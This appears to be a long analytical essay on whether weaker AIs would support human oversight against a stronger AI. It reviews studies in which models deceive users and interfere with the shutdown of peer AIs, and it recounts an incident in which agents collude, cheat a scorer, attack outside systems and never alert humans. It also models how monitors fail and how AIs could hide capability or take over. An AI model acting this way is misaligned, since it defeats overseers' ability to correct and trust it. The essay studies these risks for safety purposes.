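None of these experiments lets a weaker AI choose between human oversight and a stronger AI. An experiment offering that choice might place two AIs in a simulated data centre with a human overseer. Each AI has a harmless goal, such as proving theorems or cataloguing birds, and needs computing time to pursue it. The stronger AI can try to seize the weaker one's time and, eventually, the overseer's controls. The overseer can try to stop it, but can also inspect the weaker AI and give it a different goal. In each round the weaker AI can report what the stronger one is doing, help it, or do neither.

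The experimenters would set the capability gap by choosing how often the stronger AI wins a fight with the weaker one. They would separately set the overseer's chance of stopping the stronger AI and the risk that the overseer retrains the weaker one afterwards. Outside the laboratory, an AI that is far ahead of its rivals is usually also harder for humans to stop, which can hide the effect of the gap itself. With a wide gap, the commitment problem should lead the weaker AI to side with humans, as long as they still have a reasonable chance of winning.

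The earlier model of the weaker AI's choice gives predictions to test. Suppose humans would let the AI achieve half of what it wants if they don't retrain it, and their chance of winning is ten percentage points lower if it joins the stronger AI. Suppose also that it expects the stronger AI to leave it 20 percent of what it wants when the gap is narrow, but only 5 percent when the gap is wide. It should then support the overseer if the risk of retraining is below these levels:

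| Humans' chance of winning with its support | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 96% |
| 50% | 52% | 88% |
| 20% | Never supports | 55% |

A real model won't follow such figures exactly, but its choices should change in the same directions. If a wider gap didn't make it support the overseer more often, that would be evidence against the idea that weaker AIs turn to humans for protection.

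The experiment would also need a version without the stronger AI. Developers train models to accept human oversight, so a model might choose the overseer even when it needs no protection. In another version, a neutral AI with the same powers would replace the human overseer, to test whether the weaker AI's choice depends on the enforcer being human. The wording should avoid loaded terms. Duffy and Kim called robbers "Type A" players so that participants wouldn't react to the label, and models trained on many stories about robot revolts need the same precaution.

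A weaker AI might help defeat a stronger one without wanting human control to last. To test for this, the experimenters could let several weaker AIs vote, after the stronger AI had lost, on whether the overseer should keep its powers, and tell some of them that another strong AI would arrive later. *An experimental investigation of Hobbesian jungles* (Powell and Wilson, 2008) studied Buchanan's conjecture that people would agree unanimously to a contract against theft. Requiring unanimity would be a bad rule here if a strong AI could vote, because that AI could block any limit on itself. The experimenters could also measure how many of the weaker AIs leave the reporting to others. Having people play the same game with unequal strengths would test whether weaker players favor enforcement more than stronger ones do.

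A goal given to a model in its instructions may not matter much to the model, and the threat of losing that goal may not either. A stronger test would first train the model to have an unintended but harmless goal, and then actually retrain it with the probability it was told. Even then, a model that guesses humans will read its answers has a reason to choose oversight, since that makes it look safe. The experimenters could tell it that nobody will see its choice, but if that were a lie, later models might learn of it and have more reason to distrust humans' promises.

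## How present AI systems treat one another

A weaker AI needs human protection only if stronger AIs are its rivals, and it will seek that protection only if it sees them as rivals. Several studies from 2026 show how models treat each other when nobody has told them to be friends or enemies. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart also found one another and began to cooperate.

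### Protecting other models from shutdown

An AI that valued human control as a restraint on its rivals should not mind when people shut a rival down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 paper by Potter and colleagues, found that models often tried to prevent the shutdown of another AI. The researchers tested eight models from six companies: two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5), two Gemini 3 models (Pro and Flash), DeepSeek V3.1, GPT 5.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Each model had a task and learned of another AI and its past behavior. Nobody asked the models to protect this peer, but all eight sometimes did, against the user's instructions, by deceiving the user or interfering with the shutdown.

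Models protected cooperative peers most, at rates of up to 99 percent. They also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative, so gratitude can't be the whole explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are smaller and cheaper than the other Claude and Gemini models in the study, protected peers too, so being weaker did not make them side with the humans.

An uncooperative peer isn't necessarily dangerous, however. A model that knew only about the peer's past behaviour had little reason to expect it to seize computers or rewrite other models' goals, so it risked little by helping the peer survive. Models also resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present. Solidarity could explain this, but so could distrust of the peer, which might make a model keener to keep running. Telling the model that the peer was going to replace it would be a better test of rivalry.

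### Kindness and its limits

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied more ordinary dealings between models. They looked for welfare regard, which they define as a disposition to consider how one's actions might help or harm another being, for its own sake. They could observe only behaviour, so some of the apparent kindness may have had other causes. They put five models (Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings, where each acted as another's manager, coworker or peer, ran experiments on it, or monitored its conversations. Averaged over the settings, Opus 4.8 showed regard 38 percent of the time and the others between 27 and 32 percent.

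AI models can become rivals over something as minor as a place in a queue, although they often share instead. In one setting, a model had filled the queue for a shared computer with its own jobs, and a second agent could do nothing unless the first gave up some places. Every model sometimes gave way, Grok most often. When the first agent refused, some of the second agents tried to trick it. One Gemini agent pretended to be the system itself, announced that the simulation was over and told the other agent to cancel its jobs. The targets generally recognized such messages as false.

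In another setting, a reviewer wrote abusive comments to an agent working under the model being tested. The model could comfort that agent or file a complaint about the reviewer. Filing a complaint was the closest thing in the study to appealing to a higher authority. Claude, Gemini and GPT together offered comfort in 43 percent of cases, but no model complained in more than 10 percent.

Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models of their own family, while Grok treated other Groks worse than models from other families. Claude responded more to an agent's label than to its behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.8 could share resources with another agent, it did so 51 percent of the time if the agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15 percent if it was Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. A stronger AI might therefore gain a weaker one's help just by claiming to belong to the same family.

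The finding about size is more worrying for a weak AI. Cassel and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 to build experiments that might distress their subjects, and varied the subject among 66 models. Opus tended to voice more concern for subjects with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The rank correlation was 0.86, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly. Size predicted Opus's concern better than the subject's ability did. When the task was to make a false promise to a model with half a billion parameters, Opus reasoned that this "isn't a meaningful ethical issue".

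In these experiments, Opus had power over its subjects and was least concerned about the smallest. There may be a good reason for that, since a tiny model is less likely to have any welfare to protect. But if the strongest AI reasoned in the same way, the weakest AIs could least expect its conscience to protect them.

Opus also showed less regard for other agents when protecting them meant giving up more of its other work. As a monitor, it could step in when one agent was treating another harshly, but doing so left other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when fewer than three would go unreviewed, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. That seems sensible for a monitor, but it means a weaker AI could not count on kindness from a strong AI that had a valuable use for the weaker one's computers.

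Older models have treated other agents much worse when resources were scarce. In a simulation described by Cassel and colleagues, GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83 percent of trials and the Gemini 2.5 models did so in 50 percent, while Claude models preferred to share.

### Loyalty to a group

A shared law would be less stable if AIs saw themselves as one group and humans as another. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) measured a mild form of this in 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered a question after seeing seven other participants agree on the same wrong answer. Models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time when the participants were unlabeled, 17.4 percent when they were labeled as AI assistants like the model itself, and 11.8 percent when they were labeled as human.

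The small increase in these models' trust in AI peers was statistically significant, but the small decrease in their trust in humans was not. When the models reasoned before answering, they conformed about half as often, and the average effect of belonging to the same group was no longer significant. People showed much stronger group loyalty in a classic study that Soffer and colleagues imitated. Participants followed an obviously wrong majority 32 percent of the time when there were no groups, 58 percent when the majority was from their own group, and 8 percent when it was from the other group.

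Oddly, when a single outsider gave the right answer, models became more likely to follow their own group's wrong one, at 21.4 percent on average across three kinds of group. The effect was weakest when the outsider was human, but a person who contradicts a group of AIs might still push a wavering AI slightly towards the group.

A model loses nothing by following a wrong answer. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether agents still favor their own group when they could keep the points instead. Agents joined groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold, and spent ten rounds dividing points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made a series of single decisions about ten points. In one version it had to give them all away, and in the other it could keep some. The figures below are the points an agent gave to the member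 of its own group minus those it gave to the member of the other.

| Model | Group name alone, giving is free | Group name alone, giving has a cost | Extra effect of ten rounds together, giving has a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
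| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

On most models, a group name produced strong favouritism only when agents gave up nothing by giving. When they did have to give something up, most of the favouritism came from what they had seen their groups do. Chen confirmed this by showing agents invented histories of their groups' behaviour. The favouritism nearly vanished if an agent's group had treated both sides equally, and on all 15 OpenAI models in the study, agents favoured the other side if their own group had done so. Even GPT-6 Astra, which had split its points evenly in almost every ordinary game, responded strongly to an invented history of groups that favoured their own members.

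Group loyalty among AIs is therefore probably not fixed. Chen did not study the division between AIs and humans, but if the same rule applied to it, AIs would tend to copy the way they had seen other AIs treat people, whether fair or unfair.

Chen also gave agents a choice between a generous member of the other group and a stingy member of their own. Eleven of the 15 models favoured the generous outsider, but the four smallest stayed with their group. The smallest models were the worst at judging a partner by its record, as Khama judged Rhodes's company. Agents did not leave their group just because another was richer, even when leaving was free. But many agents running on the less capable models left if a richer group had invited them, which is the closest result here to bandwagoning.

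### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve breaking into software. Each agent was meant to work alone. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. In doing so, they found a way to leave messages for one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than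 90 percent took part.

Most were trying to find out how the test would be scored. They already had a way to get the right answers by cheating, but thought the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

About 95 percent of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale, but in July OpenAI had called the unreleased model "even more capable", so Sol was probably the weaker model.

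According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model drove the attack, while Sol agents reused what others had found. One repeated a break-in that other agents had worked out, and another used login details from the message board. This would fit weaker AIs following stronger ones, but neither investigation breaks down leaders and followers by model. The agents mostly named themselves after their tasks, so a Sol agent may not have known which model it was copying.

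Sol may even have been the more reluctant of the two to attack. It accounts for about 10 percent of the transcripts (122 of 1,196) that OpenAI found by searching for use of the message board, but only about 5 percent of the attackers. These figures are rough, and Sol agents may have had different tasks or less time.

The agents did have another kind of rank, because some had far more computing budget left than others. The agent that started the main message board handed its work to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. While it was active, this newcomer sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. It also told other agents to find agents with little budget left and recruit them for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances. When one recruit tried to delay, another agent replied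 that the results would save hundreds. The recruit reasoned that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but then apparently agreed.

Agents with little budget left served those with more, and METR reports no sign that they feared those agents. The sacrifices were often small, since many recruits believed they had already failed. One agent that still expected to pass called off its own risky experiment because the likely benefit was too small. A larger budget also gave an agent no power over the others, since the agent that gave the orders could not punish those who ignored them.

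The agents made some rules of their own. An agent could veto another's plan or ask it to wait, and the other often complied. One agent wanted to email a researcher for access to data and asked the board first. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first dropped it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures to prove who they were. But there was no penalty for breaking the rules. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, and another complained that its requests to pause had been ignored. Rules like these can help agents that want the same thing, but they would not protect a weak agent from a strong one that wanted to rob it.

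### No agent alerted a human

METR searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn people about the hacking and cheating. Between three and six considered it, but none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no obvious way to report but didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. Copies of Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the searching, and METR says it might not have noticed if Sol had lied. Still, only a large error would have hidden widespread attempts to reach humans.

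Some agents refused to take part, including two quoted by OpenAI that saw what the others were doing and judged it unethical. Others took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. This was the closest the incident came to AIs restraining other AIs. As far as the reports show, these agents acted on ethical objections rather than fear of a stronger rival, and they did not ask humans for help.

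The silence is evidence against the idea that AIs will inform on one another by default. But these agents had little reason to seek protection. One agent's success did not make another fail, and a trick that worked for one would have helped them all. No agent on the board was threatening to take over another's computers or change its goals. Reporting to humans would have ended their best chance of cheating and gained them nothing. A weaker AI that expected a stronger one to destroy it would have much more reason to seek human protection.

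### Why the agents helped one another

METR had AI systems label the reasons, sometimes several per agent, given by 100 agents that joined when the attack was busiest. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Twenty-five had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The researchers did not check these labels closely, but they suggest that most agents joined because they expected to gain something, and that goodwill was a secondary motive.

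Self-interest doesn't fully explain how the agents treated one another. They freely shared discoveries that no longer helped them. The earlier model of a weaker AI's choice would lead us to expect trade and free-riding, but METR saw little explicit trade and no attempts to free-ride. One possible reason is altruism, since METR describes a general inclination to help peers, and some agents called their own actions altruistic. If that is right, a weaker AI might hesitate to betray a stronger one even when betrayal would make the weaker AI safer.

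Cassel and colleagues raise a second possibility, that the agents saw the whole group as themselves. The agents often wrote of a "swarm" or a "collective", and nearly all were copies of one model. On this reading, an agent that gave up its run for the group would be acting out of self-interest, not generosity. That kind of loyalty might not extend to a stronger AI from another company, or even to a successor with different goals. The group also included Sol agents, which is slight evidence against this reading, though both models came from OpenAI. Some agents also suspected others of impersonating them, which would be surprising if they were sure they were all one self.

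Other commentators on the incident suggest that the agents were following a kind of unspoken agreement. An agent might reason that copies of itself will decide as it does, so if it helps, they probably will too. This would give near-identical agents a good reason to cooperate, but a weaker AI that differs from the strongest ones could not rely on the same reasoning.

OpenAI favours a simpler explanation, that it had trained the research model to work with other agents and the model kept doing so where it was not allowed. In one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more common over time, and the training rewarded them. Agents also adopted each other's goals too easily. One stopped because the attack was outside its instructions, then carried on when another agent told it to. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

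This explanation has the most direct evidence, which comes from records of how the model learned. That evidence doesn't rule out the other explanations, since training could also produce something like altruism or a shared identity. If cooperation is mainly a habit, a weaker AI might help a stronger one without considering whether this was in its interest. That would make it a poor ally for humans, but more because nobody had taught it whom to distrust than because it wanted human control to end.

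It is doubtful how far any of this goodwill would survive a real conflict of goals. Cassel and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic report on groups of Claude agents. The agents began to collude "almost immediately" when they had a private channel, and they sabotaged one another when they had conflicting objectives, even though they were all Claude.

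## Whether humans can restrain the strongest AI

A weaker AI whose goals conflict with a stronger one's would have a reason to want protection, but no reason to seek it from humans unless they can provide it. If humans have no chance of restraining the strongest AI, their promises of payment or amnesty make no difference, and siding with them brings the weaker AI only risk.

Humans can restrain the strongest AI, even if they couldn't win a war against it, if it expects to do worse by seizing power than by leaving things as they are. That depends on what humans could take away from it and how long they will be able to do so.

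### Leverage that shrinks

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain in which humans and AIs divide the world's resources. If the AIs care nothing for humans, they leave them a share for only two reasons. They may depend on something humans supply, such as labour, chips or electricity, and humans may be able to damage them if bargaining fails. The result uses three quantities:

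- θ is the AIs' independence, the fraction of their full output that they could produce without humans.
- γ is the damage humans could do, as a fraction of the same output.
- *x* is the share of resources humans need to be as well off as they were before AI.

The AIs will accept a bargain that leaves humans better off than before only if

*x* < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose humans need 20 percent of all resources. If the AIs would lose 30 percent of their output without humans, and humans could destroy another 5 percent, the right-hand side is 0.35 and the condition holds. If better robots and models cut those losses to 5 and 2 percent, the right-hand side falls to 0.07 and the condition fails.

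Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AIs become more capable, and gives reasons but no proof. AIs that can do all human work, and robots that can build computers, would end AIs' dependence on humans. The damage humans can do also shrinks relative to an AI's resources, even if humans lose none of their power. Switching off ten data centres would take a tenth of the data centres from an AI that has 100, but only a hundredth from an AI that has 1,000.

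Most of the model treats the AIs as a single party, so it leaves out the possibility that some side with humans. Weaker AIs that did so would add to γ. But humans would have to give these AIs part of their own share, so the less leverage humans have, the less they can offer.

One part of the model does let AIs differ. Aligned AIs leave humans a share *a* of their resources, while misaligned ones keep everything and so grow faster. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability *c* and take away a fraction σ of what it has. Misaligned AIs spread if and only if

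σ*c* < *a*

Punishment works only if an AI that keeps everything loses, on average, at least as much to punishment as an aligned AI gives away. If aligned AIs give humans 10 percent of their resources and monitors confiscate half of an offender's resources, the monitors have to catch at least 20 percent of offenders.

Restraining misaligned AIs gets harder if the monitors come from the same population, because some of the monitors are then misaligned too. If monitors would catch 80 percent of offenders when all monitors are aligned, misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than 75 percent of the population and take over the population if they make up more. If even aligned monitors would catch only 25 percent, that threshold falls to 20 percent. Mohseni therefore advises humans to draw monitors from outside the population they monitor.

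For these figures, Mohseni assumes that misaligned monitors never catch anyone. If half of them instead did the job properly because they feared stronger AIs, the lower tipping point would rise from 20 to 40 percent, and in the other case misaligned AIs could no longer take over. None of the agents in the Hugging Face incident alerted a human, so they behaved more like the monitors Mohseni assumes, though they had little to fear from one another.

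### What would be left without punishment

Mohseni asks how long human leverage lasts. Thompson first assumes that humans can credibly punish an AI, as in the zinc example, and then drops that assumption to see what else might restrain the AI.

Rival AIs might. Suppose several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and humans can move some of their production from one to another. The local AI can take everything at once, which gains it *S* now but only *R* in each later period, because people leave. Or it can take a moderate amount, *T*, in every period. It holds back if

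δ(*S* − *R*) ≥ *S* − *T*

where δ is the value it puts on the next period relative to this one. If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *R* is 2, it holds back as long as δ is at least 0.5.

If humans have nowhere to go, the same condition applies for a different reason. People who lose everything produce less afterwards, so a patient AI taxes them instead. Even an AI that gets only one chance to take anything can't steal what doesn't exist yet, so humans could produce only what they need to live on until it paid them in advance. Humans do worse in each of these situations than in the one before, but Thompson concludes that they face the worst outcome only if they can't punish the AI, can't leave and can't count on its patience.

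This gives a weaker AI very little reassurance, though it gives humans some. Humans survive in these situations because they produce something and pay tax to the strongest AI. They no longer enforce anything, so they can't stop it from deleting another program. The weaker AI might survive the same way, but only if its work were worth more than that of the strongest AI's own copies on the same computers.

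Thompson and Mohseni also disagree about how long human work would stay valuable. Thompson expects even a far superior AI to leave some work to people, because it has better uses for its own time. Mohseni replies that this shows only that the AI depends on humans a little, and that its dependence would have to be greater than the share humans need. Nobody has measured the dependence or the share. But in both models, once AIs are capable enough, humans lose the power to punish that a weaker AI would be relying on.

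### Oversight across a capability gap

Some of the difficulty of overseeing a more capable AI can be measured. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent that is usually more capable. In Mafia, villagers look for a killer hidden among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, the guard checks a program for a hidden flaw, and in Wargames, it tries to keep a company's AI from escaping.

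The researchers measured general ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of eleven. The researchers also calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. These are their estimates for a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game:

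| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, so that result is hardly better than chance. The estimates generally get worse as the gap widens.

A wide gap is worse in some games than in others. In Debate and Wargames, more capable guards did better, but more capable opponents did not. In Backdoor Code, more capable opponents did better, but only because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. So humans may be able to choose forms of oversight in which the strongest AI's extra ability helps it less.

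The 9.4 percent figure doesn't measure humans' chance of stopping a real escape, because the games are simple, the opponents misbehaved on the researchers' instructions, and the models are old.

Engels and colleagues also point out that humans may have to succeed repeatedly. This matters for an AI that wants human control to last, because each new generation of models may bring a new strongest AI. If humans had a 90 percent chance of restraining each one, they would have about a 35 percent chance of restraining ten in a row.

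Later experiments suggest that help from other AIs is useful only under certain conditions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked weaker models to judge a stronger model's answers to coding and logic problems. The judge saw the stronger model's defence of its answer, either alone or with a critic's opinion. With a critic, three of the five judges improved by about 14 to 16 points out of 100 on a combined measure of accuracy, and the other two didn't improve. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single good report may help nearly as much as a long argument.

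Giving a weak overseer less to judge can also help it. *FormalJudge*, a 2026 paper, tested judges and agents of four sizes from the Qwen 2.5 family. Ordinary judges got worse at detecting deception as the agents got larger. But when the judge only had to extract individual facts and a logic program drew the conclusion, accuracy stayed above 90 percent for agents of every size. This method should work best where people can state exactly what an AI must not do, which is easier for spending limits than for safety research.

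The overseers in all these experiments are language models, so the experiments show little about how well people would do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production, and no known research on how people could oversee the huge volume of code and experiments that AIs now produce.

In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. Companies have also begun to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, objects that these give less than the employee-level access OpenAI's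 chief executive had promised. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, but the argument is sound. A weaker AI could also report a dangerous new model to such evaluators, who have less to lose from stopping it than its developer does.

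### How fast the gap could grow

Humans and weaker AIs may not have long to prepare. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

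Even well-informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If companies keep releasing models at the same intervals, faster progress means a bigger jump from each model to the next. Sudden jumps make bargains fail in Powell's model of war.

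It is also becoming harder to tell how capable the strongest AI is. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* for the abilities that matter for AI research. The AI may also hide its ability. Mohseni shows that hiding benefits a highly capable AI if humans would halt any AI they knew to be that capable, provided that it gives up little by hiding and tests seldom expose it. This applies even to an aligned AI that wants to go on working, so hidden ability doesn't prove bad intentions. A weaker AI that works beside the strongest one every day might know more about its ability than humans can learn from tests.

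### Six AIs that depend on one another

Humans' chance of restraining the strongest AI also depends on how many weaker AIs support them, and each weaker AI has to guess what the others will do. Suppose there are six weaker AIs, and each joins either humans or the strongest AI. Humans have a 20 percent chance alone, plus 10 percentage points for each AI that supports them. As before, humans would leave a supporter 5 percent of what it wants (*h* = 0.05) but have a 50 percent chance of retraining it first (*d* = 0.5). The strongest AI would leave a partner 3 percent of what it wants (*s* = 0.03).

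| Other AIs that support humans | Value of supporting humans | Value of joining the strongest AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0075 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.0150 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0175 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.0200 | 0.009 |

If all six AIs support humans, none of them gains by switching, because it would get 0.009 instead of 0.02. If none of them does, none gains by switching either, because a lone supporter would get 0.0075 instead of 0.024. Both outcomes are stable with the same humans, AIs and offers. An AI should support humans if it thinks each of the other five is more than 60 percent likely to do so.

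Human strength gives weaker AIs more reason to support humans, but only if the AIs know about it. If humans had a 40 percent chance of restraining the strongest AI on their own, a weaker AI would need to think each of the others only 20 percent likely to support humans. If humans had more than a 50 percent chance on their own, it should support them whatever the others did.

Giving AIs safe ways to report also helps. If the risk of retraining fell from 50 to 25 percent, an AI would do better to support humans once two of the others did. Without such protection, support could easily break down even if every AI gave it, because each AI can also stay out. When the other five support humans, staying out is worth 0.0175, assuming humans treat bystanders as they treat supporters and the strongest AI gives bystanders nothing. An AI would therefore stay out if it thought reporting would add more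 than about six percentage points to its risk of retraining.

Trust among the weaker AIs could help or hurt humans. With these numbers, each gets 0.024 if they all join the strongest AI and only 0.02 if they all support humans, so if they could make a binding agreement, they would agree to revolt. They would instead agree to support humans if humans raised their offer from 5 percent to a little over 6, or if the AIs expected less than 2.5 percent from the strongest AI. The second condition is plausible, since the strongest AI needs each partner less once all of them have joined. In either case, without a binding agreement, they might still join the strongest AI because each expected the others to.

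So humans would be unwise to help the weaker AIs coordinate before making them a better offer than the strongest AI can. Humans don't have to win over all six at once, though, because if four were certain to support humans, the other two should follow.

### When support is plausible

As long as humans can easily restrain every AI by themselves, a weaker AI gets their protection without doing anything, and humans have little reason to reward it for helping. The strongest AI also isn't much of a danger to the weaker one yet.

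Weaker AIs also lose their reason to support humans once the strongest AI is too far ahead. Suppose it improves until each weaker AI adds only five percentage points to humans' chance of restraining it. With all six on their side, humans would have only a 50 percent chance. Each weaker AI could expect 0.0125 from supporting humans and 0.0165 from switching, so full support would no longer be stable.

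Weaker AIs' support for human control is most plausible between these two points, when the strongest AI is dangerous to them but they and humans could still restrain it together. In the coalition model, weaker AIs also sided with humans only over a limited range of human power.

In late 2026 people still control electricity, chips and data centres, so the world is probably nearer the beginning of this period than the end. But nobody can say when it will end, and METR's estimate suggests it may be short. If progress that used to take two years now takes one, humans have half as long to show they keep their promises.

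Mohseni, like Forethought, favours making agreements early, while humans can still halt the development of more capable AIs. Agreements with weaker AIs probably also need to come early, because if a weaker AI waits until the danger is obvious, humans may no longer be able to protect it.

### Whether humans would still be in control

In the six-AI example, the AIs' help raises humans' chance of success from 20 percent to 80 percent. Humans could retrain any one of these AIs and lose only ten points, but retraining all six would bring the chance back down to 20 percent. Humans' dependence on the weaker AIs would then give those AIs leverage, just as dependence gives humans leverage in Mohseni's model. The AIs could ask for more, including an end to retraining.

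A weaker AI might prefer this arrangement to ordinary human control. But the weaker AI would be valuable to humans only while the strongest AI was a threat, so it might report enough to prevent a takeover but withhold anything that would let humans end the threat permanently.

The weaker AIs that help with oversight would also need oversight themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Weaker AIs that monitor the strongest one increase the oversight people can achieve, but if they are misaligned, they also increase the oversight needed. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), a work of political theory, warns that checks that look independent can fail together when the governed system is far more capable than its overseers. Six monitors that one company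 had trained similarly could all miss the same thing, or all side with the stronger AI for the same reason.

Humans could protect themselves by making their AI helpers easy to replace. Mohseni finds that when several suppliers offer the same thing, competition leaves each no better off than if it had made no deal. That benefits the buyer, but an AI that can expect so little from humans has less reason to support them. So humans would have to give up either some control over their helpers or some of the helpers' loyalty.

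How much control humans kept would depend on what they could do without the consent of the AIs helping them. People who can check a report, replace the AI that made it and cut the power to a data centre by hand are still in charge, even if they rely on AIs to tell them where to look. If they can do none of these things, they oversee the AIs in name only. The weaker AIs would then decide whether to restrain the strongest one, and they could stop whenever it offered them more than humans did.
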